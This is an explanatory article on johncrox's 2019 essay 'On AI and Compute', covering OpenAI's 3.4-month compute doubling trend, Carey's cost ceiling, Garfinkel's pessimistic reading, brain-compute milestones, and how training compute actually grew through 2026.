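# johncrox's "On AI and Compute" and the limits of extrapolating compute trends

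## OpenAI's 2018 trend and the first estimate of when it must end

"On AI and Compute" is an essay about how long the largest AI training runs can keep growing. The forum user johncrox posted it on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum in spring 2019. It discusses OpenAI's 2018 finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel had already written replies to OpenAI. Carey argued that growth that fast would, within a few years, cost more than any company or government could pay. johncrox agreed, and asked what milestones the runs might pass before reaching that limit.

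A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, contains many adjustable numbers. Training means running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Almost all of this work is addition and multiplication, and one addition or multiplication is a FLOP (from "floating-point operation"). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The texts of 2018 and 2019 write this as FLOPS, and sometimes use the same abbreviation for a total number of operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, however many chips share the work and however long they take. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days, a unit that multiplies a rate by a time, as the kilowatt-hour does. One petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, so one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

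Doubling times can make it hard to see how fast a quantity is growing. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. Under Moore's Law, with chip capacity doubling about every two years, that factor is 1.4. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, it is about 11.5. Over five years, the first rate multiplies a quantity by less than six and the second by roughly 200,000.

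### Fifteen systems, two ways of counting

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez chose 15 results to measure for OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The results were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate how much. The earliest was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. The one that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Results from the years between included systems for speech recognition, translation and playing Atari games.

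Where a paper described its network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and learning from the image as well as classifying it triples the work. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

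(The inputs as printed multiply to slightly more, presumably because OpenAI rounded them.) Where a paper left out the details, they worked from the hardware instead. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, or GPUs, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that a third of the capacity did useful work:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

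The two estimates for AlexNet differ by less than 10%, but Google's neural translation system was harder to estimate. The hardware method gave about 2.4 petaflop/s-days for the model in the paper. The production model was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but for one pass instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the paper model's figure by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and plotted 79 petaflop/s-days. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

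Errors of that size have little effect on the estimated doubling time. Carey's notes list AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is 320,000 to 345,000 times the compute for AlexNet, depending on which AlexNet figure is used. This is the source of the "300,000 times" in OpenAI's headline. That increase is a little over 18 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take about 62 months, which matches the gap between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. A threefold error in the estimate for either system would add or remove only 1.6 doublings, changing the doubling time by about a third of a month.

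The choice of systems matters more, because Amodei and Hernandez set out to track the systems that used the most compute. They acknowledged that much good work used less. Their appendix lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much compute in the same year.

Writers in 2018 use a doubling time of 3.5 months because OpenAI only later changed its headline figure to 3.4. The correction is smaller than it looks, since the original fitted line already had a doubling time of 3.43 months, which OpenAI had rounded up. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, preserves the original caption with that number. OpenAI also changed the Moore's Law doubling time it used for comparison, from 18 months (12-fold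 growth over the period) to two years (sevenfold).

In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI traced training compute back to the perceptron of 1959. It found that compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's Law, until faster growth began around 2012. The fast trend was therefore about six years old and followed more than 50 years of slower growth.

### What OpenAI expected

The growth from 2012 came mostly from using more chips. Until 2014 most of the results on the chart came from one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years large projects used 10 to 100, and after that new training methods let researchers spread the work across even more chips, some of which Google had designed for the purpose. The chips also improved, but by much less. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez attributed a factor of around 40,000 to higher spending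 and a factor of perhaps eight to getting more computation for each dollar. On those figures, more than four-fifths of the rise on a logarithmic scale came from spending, which depends on people continuing to approve it.

OpenAI's post gave several reasons why the growth might continue. Start-ups were designing AI chips, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. Researchers could combine the new methods for spreading work across chips, multiplying their effects. Most neural-network computing still went into running finished models, so companies could switch large fleets of chips to training or afford to buy them. OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware,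 so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

OpenAI drew a cautious conclusion from its graph. It thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, and considered several more years possible given the economic incentive. It added that past trends can't establish how long a trend will last, but that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains justified starting work on safety and misuse. Carey went on to estimate when the trend would end and what it would cost, neither of which OpenAI had done.

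### Carey's cost ceiling

In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez describes this kind of forecasting as assuming that the line continues and having some intuition for what would stop it. Two months after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when cost would stop the trend. The estimate depends on how fast the cost of the largest run is rising, what that run costs now, and the most that anyone would pay.

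Carey estimated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, based on the growth in compute and the falling price of computation. With compute doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run grows tenfold in 0.97 years. For prices, Carey used AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing*. It found that the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown tenfold every four years over the past quarter-century, but that progress had recently slowed to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. One of its datasets gave 12 years, and Carey used four and 12 years as the ends of the range.

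In a footnote, Carey mistook 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, for the number of tenfold rises per year. In the correct calculation, compute multiplies by 10.8 each year while its price falls by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, so spending grows six- to ninefold a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Because 0.97 is so close to one, the mistake shifts the estimate by only a few months.

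The starting price was a rough guess of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments that led up to it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Carey also priced the final run at Google's public rental rates, which gave $35 million, then cut this to about $3 million, assuming that renting costs about ten times what Google pays internally. Both methods suggest a cost near $10 million, but neither is very precise.

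Carey used the largest existing budgets to estimate the most that anyone would spend on one experiment. The limit for a company was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The limit for the US government was 1% of national output, about $200 billion, following the precedent of the Manhattan Project; the Apollo programme had peaked at around half that share. Both limits are generous, and the first assumes that a company would put a full year's research budget into one experiment.

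Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold rise, or 3.3 tenfold steps, and each step takes 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey also considered a case in which a new kind of chip made computation 1,000 times cheaper than the existing price trend would. That would allow three more steps.

| Limit | Years from 2018, by Carey's figures | With the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One company, $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
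| US government, $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| US government, with chips a further 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey summed this up as 3.5 to 10 years. Counting from July 2018, companies would have to drop out in 2022 or early 2023 and the government by about mid-2024, with 2028 as the outer edge. To go on much beyond a decade, the trend would need an economy that itself grew tenfold or more every year. (In the same post Carey worked out which estimates of the human brain's computing power the runs would pass before then, the part that johncrox went on to develop.)

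The inputs that look weakest affect the estimate least. If AlphaGo Zero actually cost $3 million or $30 million, the estimated end of the trend moves by little more than half a year. If a company can raise ten times its research budget, that adds about 15 months at most. So even if Carey's spending limits were arbitrary, they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion much. OpenAI's trillion-dollar remark is no more reassuring, because a $5 million hardware bill that grows six- to ninefold a year reaches a trillion dollars in under seven years.

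If compute had instead doubled every six months, with the other inputs unchanged, the company limit would arrive after 6.4 to 9.4 years, about twice as late. The price of chips would also matter much more, because cheaper hardware would offset a larger share of each year's growth. This is consistent with Carey's claim about the 3.5-month trend, since a slowdown to a six-month doubling would itself end that trend. But the dates are a poor guide to when training runs will stop getting bigger. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that total compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, well short of the six- to ninefold growth that the old trend required.

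Carey called the figures upper bounds. The trend could end sooner, abruptly or gradually, if, for instance, AI research proved less economically useful than people hoped. The calculation shows how long the trend could last if someone were willing to spend $20 billion on a training run, but not that anyone is likely to do so.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more optimistic. In June 2018 he told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five more years on "today's proven hardware technologies", according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasts 800 years, and said that after five more years it would last 100 million years. These numbers fit an unbroken trend, which would multiply compute by another 145,000. His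 written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was milder. It also said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but promised only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years, and pointed to more than 45 start-ups working on AI hardware.

Carey called the spoken version bold, since by then companies would have fallen behind and the government could keep up for at most another year. The two positions were closer than this suggests. At 2018 prices, a run 145,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero would cost about $1.5 trillion. Five years of falling prices, at Carey's two rates, would reduce this to between $80 billion and $550 billion. For a company to afford the run at $20 billion, chips would have to be four to 28 times cheaper than the price trend implied. That would be a large improvement for 45 start-ups to achieve in five years, though far smaller than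 the 1,000-fold improvement Carey had been willing to consider.

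## What johncrox argued in 2019

johncrox published *On AI and Compute* (2019) on 3 April 2019. OpenAI's trend, which johncrox calls "AI Moore's Law", had at first looked to johncrox like a sign that powerful AI was close. Carey and Garfinkel had drawn gloomier lessons from the same graph, and the post works out how much of each reply to accept.

"On AI and Compute" accepts almost all of Carey's cost argument. Carey's $20 billion limit for a company allowed roughly four years of growth beyond AlphaGo Zero. johncrox counted those years from October 2017, when DeepMind released the program. By the time johncrox wrote in March 2019, almost a year and a half had passed. That left about 2.5 years at most, so companies would fall behind the trend around autumn 2021. Counting from the date of Carey's article instead would move the limit nine months later. Carey's other case, in which the US government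 pays, would add more than a year, but johncrox leaves it out.

Growth might also have stopped already. johncrox argued that companies try to keep their research budgets fairly steady, so a huge training run would have to take money from other research, but conceded in a footnote that Amazon and Google were both raising their budgets. AlphaGo Zero was still the last system whose compute OpenAI had estimated, and johncrox assumed that the trend had continued since then only "for lack of good data". Every date in the post that depends on the trend therefore includes about 18 months of growth that johncrox could not check.

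### Garfinkel's case for pessimism

*Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (Garfinkel, 2018), a December 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, argued that OpenAI's data could just as easily be a reason to expect very capable systems later. Most people had taken it as a reason to expect them sooner. If the compute behind AI's progress since 2012 had grown faster than people realised, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. Such fast growth is also harder to sustain. So if compute is a main driver of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced by then than people expected.

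Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's Law would have attributed the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to a sevenfold increase in compute, or just under three doublings. OpenAI found about 18 doublings, so each one produced roughly a sixth of the progress this person had supposed.

Garfinkel considered this roughly the default reading, because people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research inputs as a warning. The drug industry worries about "Eroom's Law" (Moore's name backwards), the observation that progress on new drugs has stayed steady while research spending has grown exponentially. Economists have described similar problems in agriculture and chip manufacturing. Garfinkel thought anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give clear reasons.

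Garfinkel added that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher, the trend is of little use for predicting the future. In *Reinterpreting AI and Compute*, the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a user called Vaniver suggested that researchers with large and small computing budgets might come to share fewer methods, which would slow progress further.

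### Capability as a product

johncrox answered Garfinkel with an equation:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

"Algorithms" stands for how effectively a system uses its compute, and human-level AI arrives when Capability reaches the level of the human brain. OpenAI had shown that Compute was higher than people thought. So either Capability was higher too, which was johncrox's first reaction, or Algorithms was lower, which is how johncrox understood Garfinkel. johncrox granted that lowering the estimate of Algorithms is the better default, but thought our view of AI's capabilities is imprecise enough to allow for raising the estimate of Capability somewhat. But johncrox argued that the forecast for human-level AI need not get worse if training runs pass the brain's computing power before the trend ends.

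The equation alone doesn't support that last step. If Compute is ten times higher than we thought and Capability is unchanged, then Algorithms is ten times lower, and AI is exactly as far from the human level as before, though the forecast for future progress changes. Suppose Capability rose a millionfold between 2012 and 2018, an arbitrary figure. Better algorithms must have contributed a factor of about 140,000 if compute grew sevenfold, but only 3.3 if it grew 300,000-fold. When spending reaches its limit, most further progress has to come from algorithms, which in the second case have been improving very slowly. Johncrox's own equation therefore leads to something close to Garfinkel's conclusion.

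One LessWrong commenter asked what it meant to "revise Algorithm downward". The commenter doubted that comparing changes in capability with changes in compute revealed much about the current value of Algorithm, and wondered whether johncrox meant its rate of increase. The current value would be hard to calculate from OpenAI's data, because that would mean dividing Capability by Compute, and nobody has a unit of capability that can measure both AlphaGo Zero and a human being. A graph of growth over six years is better evidence of how fast algorithms improved, and Garfinkel's pessimism depends only on that rate.

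The argument therefore depends on the comparison with the brain, and Garfinkel had anticipated this argument in a footnote. Someone making it would have to estimate the minimum compute needed to match a brain, using evidence unrelated to recent returns on compute. They would then have to show that this much compute will become available before growth stops and would be nearly enough to train systems that can do a large share of what people can do. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all of these steps compelling. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would only mean reaching that much compute sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten.

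johncrox attempted the estimate and the timing but never claimed that compute would be nearly enough. On the contrary, the post expects a wait for better algorithms. That makes the disagreement with Garfinkel narrower than it first looks: both expected growth in compute to stop, and neither thought that a brain-sized training run would be sure to produce human-level AI.

### Eighteen years and 300 years

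The milestones come from Carey, and the first is the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years. An AI with that much compute should learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an 18-year-old, provided it has similar data, similar built-in knowledge and an equally efficient way of learning. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting that last condition.

AI systems learn more slowly than people, so Carey added a second, larger milestone, the compute needed to run a brain for 300 years. The figure comes from AlphaGo Zero, which played about 2.5 million games against itself before it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour per game, a person would need 285 years of continuous play, which Carey and johncrox round to 300.

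Both depend on how many operations per second a brain is worth. At johncrox's preferred figure of 10^16 FLOP/s:

18 years = 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, which gives 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP

300 years = 9.5 × 10^9 seconds, which gives 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Carey used a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, which makes both milestones 100 times larger. The table shows when the trend would have reached each one, assuming it started from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017 and grew tenfold every 0.97 years.

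| Brain's speed | 18 years of running | Date on trend | 300 years of running | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | Already passed | 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Already passed |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Spring 2019 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2020 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Early 2021 | 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP | Mid-2022 |

With companies dropping out around autumn 2021, the trend reaches the 300-year milestone with more than a year to spare if the brain estimate is 10^16, but does not reach it in time if the estimate is 10^18.

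johncrox's own dates are slightly later because of rounding. The post rounds the 18-year milestone up to 10^25 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero down to 10^23, so the gap becomes 100-fold and takes until late 2019 to close. With unrounded figures the gap is 35-fold, and the trend would have closed it at about the time the post appeared.

Carey also considered the compute needed to simulate the evolution of the brain, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years. That would take at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP, far beyond what the trend could reach. Carey thought this milestone was too demanding because human designers can supply most of the learning algorithm instead of having a computer search for it. Both writers guessed that human-level AI would need roughly the compute of the two smaller milestones, though Carey was very uncertain.

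### Why johncrox chose a smaller brain

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, depending on how much detail a simulation includes. johncrox argued that this detail is irrelevant because a simulation has to reproduce a physical brain, including processes that may not contribute to useful thinking, whereas an AI system only has to match what the brain can do.

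Carey had made the same point, writing that simulation might overstate the requirement by a factor of ten or more. In explaining the median, Carey multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million operations per second per neuron and gave the result as 10^18, but the product is 1.2 × 10^17. Correcting this error would remove about half the gap between Carey and johncrox on a logarithmic scale.

The lower figures come from comparing parts of the brain with software that does a similar job. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with machine-vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^13 FLOP/s in johncrox's account. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also used comparisons with the auditory system and the cerebellum, and arrived at 10^16. A commenter on the EA Forum objected to the scaling because the retina is small and mostly separate, whereas the rest of the brain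 is heavily interconnected, and communication between parts is often the bottleneck in large computers. johncrox replied that computers come closer to the brain in communication than in processing.

Later work supports 10^16 FLOP/s as a reasonable choice. *Brain computation report*, published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, separates estimates based on the brain's mechanisms from those based on its functions. Its mechanistic estimate for learning and ordinary signalling between neurons is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. So the mechanistic approach, which johncrox distrusted, can also produce figures around 10^16 when the model leaves out unnecessary biological detail.

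### The price of a brain-sized run

johncrox priced a 10^25 FLOP run in late 2019 at about $700 million, or $2 billion to $3 billion if one project had to bear the full cost of its hardware. The post says only that it scaled up the earlier cost 100 times and halved prices every four years, but Carey's figures for AlphaGo Zero reproduce both results. Two years of falling prices divide the cost by the square root of two:

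$10 million × 100 ÷ 1.41 ≈ $710 million

$35 million × 100 ÷ 1.41 ≈ $2.5 billion

Using the unrounded 35-fold gap lowers the two figures to under $300 million and under $1 billion. Either way, the cost was well within Google's yearly research budget, and johncrox called such a run feasible, though significant.

Reaching the 300-year milestone would take another 14 months of the trend or, if the trend ended, "a few decades of cost decreases". The second estimate looks too long if companies kept spending as much as the 18-year run had cost, because the 300-year milestone needs about 16 times the compute. The price would have to halve four times, which would take 16 years.

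### The forecasts

johncrox made one forecast that depended on the trend and several that did not:

- If the trend continued, training runs would pass both the 18-year and 300-year milestones within two years, by spring 2021.
- Even if the trend slowed, johncrox expected an 18-year-equivalent run within five years, by spring 2024.
- After the milestones there would be "some level of hardware overhang": enough computing power for human-level AI would exist before the algorithms to use it. Governments and large firms would compete to develop such systems, and costs would halve about every four years, gradually letting in others.
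- The missing breakthroughs would come eventually. They would probably be in software, which AI safety experts would find harder to monitor and foresee than hardware.

The five-year forecast implied much slower growth than the trend. Compute had to double only about every 13 months to get from AlphaGo Zero's level to 10^25 FLOP by spring 2024.

johncrox gave no date for human-level AI. If existing algorithms needed only more compute, it could in theory be months away, a possibility that johncrox found completely counterintuitive but legitimate. At the other end, johncrox thought a wait of centuries unlikely. The post also says what would undermine the overhang argument: if matching a brain took more than a couple of extra orders of magnitude of compute, the necessary hardware could be many decades away.

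johncrox cited AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, as a warning of how fast AI could advance once the software worked. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and surpassed the best human players in under two hours. Commenters replied that humans are poorly adapted to chess, and that the two-hour figure excludes all the engineering and test runs that came first.

### Replies on the forums

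Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the use of compute as the yardstick. Shah asked whether johncrox would agree with Garfinkel if we knew what level of performance corresponded to human-level AI, such as learning Atari games from only 10,000 samples, and found that more persuasive than a comparison with the brain. johncrox said yes, as long as people had already known roughly how far AI was from that level and how fast it was advancing. Shah had no such metric to offer, but trusted forecasts based on researchers' impressions of progress more than forecasts based only on compute. Shah thought that people who had based forecasts on such impressions without knowing how fast compute was growing should lengthen their timelines.

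johncrox had less faith in impressions, and preferred compute partly because it was easiest to measure. By 2026 johncrox was giving more weight to results. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), another johncrox post, tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and argues that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed.

The milestones are based on comparing training to a human lifetime, but a later LessWrong commenter thought evolution was a better comparison, because researchers try many designs and settings before a successful run, much as evolution tried many brains. The commenter gave the 18-year and 300-year figures little weight and treated brain evolution as the only safe upper bound. The 18-year figure was not a lower bound either, since the brain may not be especially efficient. In the discussion of Garfinkel's piece, another LessWrong commenter had estimated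 the cost of such a search. Hardware to run a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s would cost about $400 million, but for a company to make 1,000 year-long training attempts at once would cost $400 billion, twice what Carey thought the US government might spend.

johncrox's own analogy ran into similar trouble. By johncrox's reckoning, AlphaZero had about the computing power of a blackbird, so advances should become more impressive as systems approached human size. An EA Forum commenter replied that blackbirds are far more impressive than AlphaZero: they cope with the real world, and they don't get millions of practice games. johncrox agreed about the blackbird, and suggested that training resembles evolution while the trained system resembles the animal. But if so, a training run the size of a human lifetime has no special significance. The comparison also suggests that the algorithms of 2019 were well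 behind the brain's, which makes a brain-sized run weaker evidence that human-level AI is near.

Commenters on both forums also challenged the cost ceiling, arguing that if AI companies wanted far more chips, manufacturers would build more factories and design more specialised processors, and prices would fall faster than the general trend. johncrox conceded on the EA Forum that Carey's price figures described general-purpose chips, and that the post may have underestimated the gains to come from AI chips. One commenter on *Reinterpreting AI and Compute* had heard that a tenfold increase in production typically halves the unit price. If that held for AI chips, a 2,000-fold increase in production would make them about ten times cheaper, enough to extend the trend by a little over a year.

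## How training compute and spending grew after 2018

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's chart and concluded that growth in the largest runs had stalled at about the time OpenAI published it. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that set the record in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by Lyzhov's estimate, and closer to twice as much by other estimates. Either way, the record doubled no more than once between October 2017 and May 2020, whereas it would have doubled nine times at the earlier rate of once every 3.4 months. GPT-3 still held the record in early 2021.

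### One trend or two

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, thought that both OpenAI and Lyzhov had used too few systems. They collected 123, dating from 1952 to 2022. Between 2012 and 2022, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year, compared with 11.5-fold in OpenAI's trend. For OpenAI's period alone, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured those years about right.

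Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017, from a doubling time of about four months to about five. The other is that a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, because big companies had begun to pay for larger projects than before. On this view, the compute used by ordinary systems doubled every four to five months both before and after 2017, while the doubling time for the largest systems lengthened from three months to almost nine. OpenAI would then have fitted one trend to both groups and counted the jump between them as growth. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this second explanation, mainly because it fitted the years after 2017 better.

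The split between large systems and the rest is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they weren't confident in the distinction. The split has also produced a poor forecast. The trend line for large systems, which doubles every 9.9 months, stood at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. By July 2025 it reaches only 1.4 × 10^25, a level that GPT-4 had passed in March 2023. Doubling every 5.7 months from the same starting point gives 1.2 × 10^26 by July 2025, about a quarter of the largest run in Epoch AI's table of models for that month.

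Estimates of compute growth depend heavily on whether they include two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them makes growth look faster in trends that end in 2017 and slower in trends that start that year. For record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues' table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without them, though their text gives the first figure as a year. The trend without them also fits better, accounting for 93% of the variation instead of 66%. If the two systems were outliers, growth was fairly steady and DeepMind was briefly ahead of the trend. Otherwise, the compute record barely rose for three years.

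Both the 3.4-month doubling trend and the stall after it may come largely from one mistaken estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate, without explaining the difference. If the lower figure is right, the largest training run as of May 2018 was an image classifier at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 36 times as much compute two years later. The compute used in the largest training run would then have doubled about every 4.7 months from AlexNet to OpenAI's post, and at nearly the same rate from the post to GPT-3.

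### A training run that costs more than the United States produces

A month before Sevilla and colleagues published, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had worked out what OpenAI's trend would cost if it continued. Their paper is also called *AI and Compute*. They used Google's rental price for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed, and at first held it constant. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. After that it would pass some well-known public projects:

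| Cost of the largest run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme's yearly share of US output, about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would delay the last date only slightly. It would move to November 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Chips would run short at about the same time. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By December 2025, a single training run would need every chip in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the estimate would move that date by only a year.

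Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but their own figures contradict this. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the value on their trend line for its release date was 20,000. The shortfall is two and a half doublings, or more than eight months of growth. They also put the increase since AlexNet at 600,000-fold, or one doubling every 4.8 months. Later in the paper, they acknowledged that GPT-3 fell below the line and that a slowdown might already have begun.

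Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but very large training runs continued. They calculated that a language model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or about 240,000 petaflop/s-days. That is 68 times GPT-3's compute, reached in under three years, which means compute doubled every 5.6 months.

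### The old trend extended to December 2026

Growth has stayed near that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run in its table of models is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The estimates may also be too high, since Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders' figures for its models had typically been overestimates.

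The 3.4-month trend would have gone much further. Starting from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, with OpenAI's original estimate of its compute, there are 110 months to December 2026:

110 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 32.4 doublings

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^32.4 ≈ 9 × 10^32 FLOP

Lohn and Musser's figure for the end of 2021, converted from petaflop/s-days, is a little over 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. From there:

60 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 17.6 doublings

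8.6 × 10^25 × 2^17.6 ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

The first answer is about 1.8 million times Grok 4's compute, and the second is about 40,000 times. No plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate would close either gap.

The two answers also differ from each other by a factor of nearly 50. Both assume the same doubling time, so the gap comes from their starting points. In October 2017, Lohn and Musser's line was at about 35 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took 1,860. Presumably they used a line fitted to all the systems on OpenAI's chart, which runs through the middle of them, whereas a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero runs along the top.

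Carey and johncrox both started from AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on the chart. The fitted line was 50 times lower, a gap that takes 19 months to close at 3.4 months per doubling. Starting from the line would therefore have moved the 18-year milestone at 10^16 FLOP/s from spring 2019 to late 2020. It would also have delayed the date when companies could no longer pay by a similar amount, so the order of events that mattered to johncrox would have stayed the same. The starting point affects a forecast of how much compute a run would use in a given year far more than a forecast of when the trend would end.

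The measured rate of later growth also depends on the starting point. Training compute doubled every eight months between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, but every 5.8 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

### Did money stop the trend?

The trend broke when the largest runs cost around $10 million, a two-thousandth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a company, so that limit cannot have been the cause. The public estimates that Sevilla and colleagues collected even show the cost of the most expensive runs falling, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that companies had run out of money. Nobody could have paid for the runs the trend required by 2026, but the trend ended long before costs reached Carey's limit.

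Sevilla and colleagues listed four other possible causes. The first was the global chip shortage, which began in 2020, too late to have caused the apparent stall in growth two years earlier. It may have made the stall worse, since graphics processors sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price in 2021.

Engineering problems fit the timing better. The largest networks no longer fit on one chip, so developers had to split them across many and keep data moving between them. One copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, took up 280 GPUs. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided it could not afford to retrain the model. Lohn and Musser thought traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.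 Developers evidently overcame that obstacle, so it can explain a delay but not a lasting limit.

The third suggestion is that individual laboratories had limited budgets. OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, but if it planned to run many experiments, it could not spend much of that on any one. This spending limit is far lower than Carey's, and it changes whenever investors change their minds. The last possibility is that companies were training larger systems in secret, which is hard to test.

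Carey had also suggested that the trend might end early because AI research might not pay. That seems the most convincing explanation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought DeepMind publicity, whereas GPT-3 was a product that OpenAI could sell. Lohn and Musser noted that OpenAI then seemed to focus on adapting GPT-3 for uses such as writing code, instead of training a much larger model. Investment surged once a product had found a mass market. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

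### Budgets that did not stay fixed

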